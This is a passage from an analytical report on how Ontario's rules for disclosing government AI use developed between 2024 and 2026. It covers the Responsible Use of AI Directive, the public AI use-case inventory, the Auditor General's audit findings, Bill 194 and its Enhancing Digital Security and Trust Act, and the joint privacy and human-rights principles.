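| Present framework page | Essentially the same | Processes will be in place to "learn more about decisions" |

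The first commitment lost its "why" and its mention of rights. The change to the third is more serious, because the page no longer promises a process for challenging a decision. A refused applicant who can learn more about the decision may find out that the software misread her rent. If she can also challenge the decision, someone has to consider whether to correct it. She may still have an appeal or a claim under general law. The present wording is close to the alpha principles' narrow idea of redress.

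The change probably dates from late 2024 or later. The older page, with "challenge", does not mention the binding directive, while the Government of Ontario writes on the current page that the directive "took effect December 1, 2024". A smaller wording change supports this date. The second priority changed from "AI use the people of Ontario can trust" to "AI use that people in Ontario can trust", and the Law Commission was still quoting the older form in its 2024 submission on Bill 194, according to Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*. It seems more likely that the government changed both phrases in a single rewrite than at different times.

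In the same period, a summary of the directive replaced the beta principles on the page. The old web address of the alpha principles now leads to that page too.

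## How disclosure became a binding requirement, 2024 to 2026

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on December 1, 2024. It gave ministries their first AI-specific duty to tell people when a service they use or a decision about them involves AI. Unlike the ODS drafts, the directive binds officials because the Management Board of Cabinet issued it.

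### Whom the Directive binds

The Directive applies to all ministries and provincial agencies that want to use AI to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions for one. Each such application is a "use case". The Directive applies whether a ministry built the system, bought it or found it free online. It also covers services that "include AI functionality", so it probably covers contractors such as the recruitment firm in Scassa's example. It does not cover hospitals, universities or municipalities.

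The Directive defines an AI system as one that "makes inferences" from its input to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. The benefits ministry's scoring software clearly meets this definition. A program that refuses everyone whose income is above a fixed limit probably does not, although the ODS would have called it data-driven technology. Disclosure therefore became compulsory for a narrower range of systems than the 2020 drafts had covered. The government left the question of how the rules apply to systems ministries were already using in December 2024 to later operational policies.

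### What ministries must tell the public and each other

A duty to the public arises when people deal directly with a service that uses AI, such as a chatbot, or when AI is "involved in" a decision that directly affects someone, such as whether she qualifies for a benefit. The phrase "involved in" seems broad enough to include a score that a caseworker reads before deciding, a case that had puzzled a reviewer of the alpha principles.

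In both situations the ministry must publicly disclose that it uses AI in the process and give people an accessible way to ask about it. It does not have to write to each applicant, so a notice on the program's web page might be enough. It also does not have to explain individual results. One of the Directive's six principles is that "meaningful explanations of decisions are made available", but its requirements section does not include that duty. A refused applicant could learn that software scored her application without learning why her score was high. A federal department would usually have to include an explanation with the refusal.

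The Directive also rules out any new way to have a decision reviewed. The applicant keeps whatever appeal existing law gives her.

Each ministry must report its use cases and their risks once a year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the Directive. That ministry reports to the Treasury Board and the Management Board. The public gets only a list of use cases, and there is no rule about what an entry should contain. Provincial agencies publish their own lists and report to the ministries that oversee them. The Directive does not require anyone to publish a risk assessment, whereas federal departments must publish their impact assessments.

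### Officials, exemptions and breaches

Deputy ministers and the heads of agencies must ensure that their organizations comply. This largely meets the request of the reviewer who wanted the ODS to name an individual, such as the head of a department. An associate deputy minister maintains the Directive and must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due around December 2026.

A ministry or agency can ask the Management Board to exempt it from all or part of the Directive in "exceptional circumstances". It must document its reasons in a business case, but nobody has to publish the request or the result. An outsider who finds no notice about a system therefore cannot tell whether the ministry has an exemption, has broken the rules, or does not use AI.

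The Directive contains no penalty for non-compliance. The Chief Information Security Officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent and significant security risk, but no official has a comparable power over a system that a ministry has failed to disclose.

### What came from the earlier guidance

The documented link is between the Directive as a whole and the Trustworthy AI Framework, since the government presents the Directive as part of the Framework. The Directive itself cites neither of the ODS drafts. Any connection between a particular duty and the earlier guidance is an inference from similar content:

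| Duty under the Directive | Closest earlier text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use in services and decisions | Alpha principles' call for disclosure; notice rules proposed in 2021 | Now compulsory |
| Provide a way to ask about AI use | Alpha principles' "meaningful information about the logic" of a decision | Compulsory, but about the use of AI in general |
| Publish a list of use cases | 2021 catalogue; inventories under the Digital and Data Directive | A separate duty for AI |
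| Make senior officials responsible | Alpha principles' call to identify who answers for a system | Assigned to deputy ministers and agency heads |
| Report uses and risks every year | None | New |

The evidence that the Directive drew on earlier documents is strongest for the ethical principles. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) quotes the beta version, in which the government wrote that "a meaningful explanation should be made available" and should cover the consequences of a decision. The Directive's transparency principle has nearly the same phrase and also mentions consequences, so its drafters probably worked from the beta text. There is no comparable evidence for the transparency guidelines. The Directive has no requirements corresponding to the alpha principles' periodic audits and process for redress.

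### Three entries in the inventory

The Government of Ontario published its list, *AI use cases in the OPS* (Ontario Public Service), on December 1, 2025, exactly a year after the Directive took effect. The list had three entries after an update on June 9, 2026. The first version probably had two, because its file was smaller and the third system launched later in December 2025.

All three are tools for government staff. One is a general assistant that writes and summarizes text. Another, REGi, finds and counts the requirements in Ontario's nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations. The third is a chatbot for social assistance workers, and it comes closest to decisions about individuals. The Government of Ontario fills in its nine fields as follows:

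- **Name:** AI Assistant - Social Assistance.
- **Ministry:** Children, Community and Social Services.
- **Description:** a chatbot that will give more than 10,000 staff "instant, accurate access to information" and support consistent interpretation of policy.
- **Launch date:** December 19, 2025.
- **AI capabilities:** a large language model with search and "retrieval augmented generation", which means that the software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and writes its answer from them.
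- **Autonomous:** no.
- **Human in the loop:** a human "inputs a prompt and interprets the output".
- **User base:** internal.
- **Data:** policy documents, job aids, computer guides, and social assistance legislation, regulations and directives.

An applicant can learn from this that her caseworker may have asked a chatbot about the rules and that the listed sources do not include her file, but not how often the chatbot gets a rule wrong. All three entries use the same sentence about the human's role, which does not specify whether a worker has to check the chatbot's answer against the regulation before refusing someone. It is also unclear whether the ministry has to notify applicants. If a worker refuses a claim because of the chatbot's answer about a rule, AI was arguably "involved" in the decision, even though the public does not use the tool.

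The 2021 catalogue had fields for purpose, reach, potential impacts, internal use policies and technical details. The new inventory covers purpose in its description field, the technology under capabilities, and a little of the reach under user base. It also adds useful fields for the launch date and the data, and two on human control. But the government no longer reports potential impacts. A ministry could complete all nine fields for its scoring software without mentioning that a high score might lead to someone losing her benefits. Ministries already have to assess such risks and report them internally, so publishing a sentence about them would take little extra work.

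The Government of Ontario's list excludes systems that follow fixed rules, systems still in planning, emergency uses until the emergency is over, and anything the government could withhold under freedom of information law, including for commercial reasons. The 2020 courthouse screening tool, a decision tree, would no longer qualify. It still appears in the older catalogue on the government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, which has eight items, at least two of them marked as under review and unavailable to the public. The Law Commission of Ontario found that the catalogue contained the same eight tools in June 2024 as in March 2021, and took this as proof that listing had to be a legal obligation. The list produced under that obligation is so far shorter than the older catalogue.

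### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, contains no findings on the inventory or on notices to the public. The auditors finished their fieldwork in November 2025, just before the inventory appeared. They did find problems that limit what a ministry can disclose.

The clearest case is the Document Verification Service, which will let people prove their identity online before they use government services. Users take a live video, smiling or moving their faces on request, and facial recognition software checks that they are real and match their documents. The auditors found that the ministry had bought a proprietary product that "lacked transparency" in how it reaches decisions. If the software rejects someone, the ministry may not be able to explain why. Rejections could have more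 serious consequences in future, because the government expects people to use the service for social assistance.

The testing was also weak. The supplier's 2022 report described its test group of 214 people as "too small", and the group was not representative of the population. The ministry had not challenged these limitations. It has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it on diverse users and offering alternatives such as in-person service, but the auditors have not verified this.

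The Auditor General of Ontario judged the product against a requirement to choose systems that can describe their reasoning, and attributed that requirement to the Directive. The Directive's published text does not include it. The requirement may come from the AI Playbook, a guideline on how to meet the Directive's requirements. If so, one of the more demanding transparency rules is in a supporting document.

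The auditors also found that about 12,000 staff visited some 400 public AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI site, accounted for about 6% of staff use, and other popular ones for 94%. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they did there. If a caseworker had pasted an applicant's file into a public chatbot, the Directive would have applied, but the ministry might never have known that it had something to disclose. The ministry says it has blocked high-risk sites since the audit.

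The ministry can also lose track of systems after they are approved. A committee of executives endorses each project and a technology council approves it, but the ministry had not decided who should track projects after that, or on what schedule.

The auditors' list of six key systems is a rough check on the inventory. REGi is on both lists, and the general assistant in the inventory is almost certainly Copilot Chat. Two other systems on the auditors' list were due for release in December 2025: Microsoft's Copilot for office software, and a chatbot that answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions. Neither was in the inventory the following June. They may have been late or exempt from disclosure, but the government does not publish its reasons for leaving a system out. The social assistance chatbot is in the inventory but not on the auditors' list.

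### The Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act

Meanwhile, the government had introduced Bill 194 in May 2024. The bill contained the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA) (Government of Ontario, 2024), which could reach much further than the Directive. The Act can apply to ministries, municipalities, school boards, children's aid societies and other bodies subject to freedom of information law, including hospitals and universities.

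Section 5 would require an organization to inform the public about its use of AI, adopt an accountability framework, manage risks, follow any set requirements and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 adds disclosure and human oversight for specific uses. But both sections apply only to organizations that cabinet names in a regulation, and only in circumstances the regulation specifies. Cabinet also decides what information an organization must provide and who is exempt. Until cabinet makes such a regulation, no organization has a duty under either section.

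Even with regulations, EDSTA would do little to help individuals in court. A breach does not invalidate a decision, so an applicant could not overturn a refusal just because a hospital or city had hidden its use of AI. The Act also creates no duty of care that could support a lawsuit.

### The dispute over Bill 194

The Law Commission of Ontario objected mainly that the bill contained less than the government had already promised. The Framework, as it stood in June 2024, guaranteed a process to challenge decisions made with AI, and the beta principles called for meaningful explanations and respect for human rights. The bill's AI provisions ran to about a page and a half and included none of these. The bill also did not create a public register, despite the commitment to "no AI in secret". The Commission read the bill as leaving out police, courts and tribunals, where it considered the risks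 highest.

In November 2024, a second *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) gave the legislature's justice committee exact wording for amendments. Every public body would have had to list its AI systems on a provincial register before using them. For riskier systems, the register would also have shown how the system works, what data trained it, and the results of audits and impact assessments. People subject to a decision that AI made or aided would have received notice of the AI and of their right to contest the decision. An independent AI commissioner would have overseen these requirements.

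Open North's *Reflecting on the missed opportunity of Ontario’s Bill 194* describes the detailed submissions, including those from Scassa and the privacy commissioner, as almost uniform on the content and scale of the changes needed. In the second-reading debate at the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024), a member urged the government to take the Law Commission's recommendations seriously and recalled that a member opposite had described the bill as "in flux".

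The government responded by keeping the bill almost unchanged. The only notable change, according to Cardy (2025) in *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, was to exclude the Legislative Assembly. The preamble to the enacted version, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), still mentions privacy in connection with AI but not human rights. Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, called the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight a cause for concern, as Singh (2024) reported in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*.

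There is a reasonable case for the government's approach. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, credits this kind of law with providing a durable foundation while requirements change with the technology. But the Law Commission had already warned that nothing guarantees the regulations will cover the missing subjects, and that the public may have no say in them. The government's timing also weakens the case for waiting. The bill received royal assent on November 25, 2024, and the Directive took effect six days later with a basic disclosure duty for ministries. The government could presumably have put a version of that duty in the Act for everyone else.

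### In force, without AI regulations

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA, including its AI provisions, into force on January 29, 2025. As of December 2026, however, the AI provisions seem to have had no practical effect, because there is no sign of a regulation on AI.

The province filed its first two EDSTA regulations in March 2026, and both took effect on July 1. One covers cyber security, and the other requires school boards to notify parents or older students when they share a student's digital information with an outside software provider. The notice may reveal some AI products, but only because they receive student data. The law firm Hicks Morley pointed out in a note to clients, *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), that neither regulation dealt with AI.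 The following month, Christopher Parsons, a director in the privacy commissioner's office, called the Act "no more than an empty shell", according to Urosevic's *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (2026).

The latest dated source, the OECD entry of September 9, 2026, describes the benefits to expect "if regulations are approved". The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* says the government will continue to consult on "potential requirements" for the broader public sector. In the meantime, the province's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page says organizations can use the Directive's principles in their own AI policies. Hospitals and school boards are therefore in roughly the same position as ministries were in 2020, with provincial AI guidance that they are not required to follow.

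### The joint principles of January 2026

Kosseim's office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published their own guidance on January 21, 2026, for ministries and the broader public sector alike. The IPC and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the IPC is the privacy commissioner's office) divides transparency into four parts:

- **Visible:** the institution publishes a plain account of the system from design to retirement, including its purpose, its sources of personal data and its possible effects on people. It also tells people when they are dealing with AI or reading something AI produced.
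- **Understandable:** the institution knows how the system works and why it might make errors, and keeps enough technical records to account for its decisions.
- **Explainable:** it can describe how and why the system produced a result, in terms that suit the audience.
- **Traceable:** it can assemble a full record of the model, the training data and the system's performance, including failures.

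The commissioners sent Ontario's top civil servant a comparison of their joint principles with the Directive. In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, they write that the two sets of principles "align and complement one another", and that theirs gives institutions guidance "beyond disclosing AI use". Under the Directive, the benefits ministry has to disclose that it uses scoring software and answer questions about it. Under the joint principles, it would also publish what data the software uses and how a score may affect people, and it would be able to tell a refused applicant why her score was high. It would be hard to follow the joint principles with a product as opaque as the one the auditors found in the identity service.

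The comparison understates the differences between the two texts because it covers only their principles and leaves out the Directive's detailed requirements, including a clause that creates no new way to have a decision reviewed. The commissioners want people to have at least a right of review for lower-risk automated decisions, and the choice of a human decision-maker for high-risk ones that could materially affect their well-being.

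The commissioners strongly encourage institutions to adopt the principles but do not require it. However, they write that they will rely on the principles when assessing how organizations use AI, so a ministry that ignores the principles may have to defend that choice if either office looks into one of its systems.
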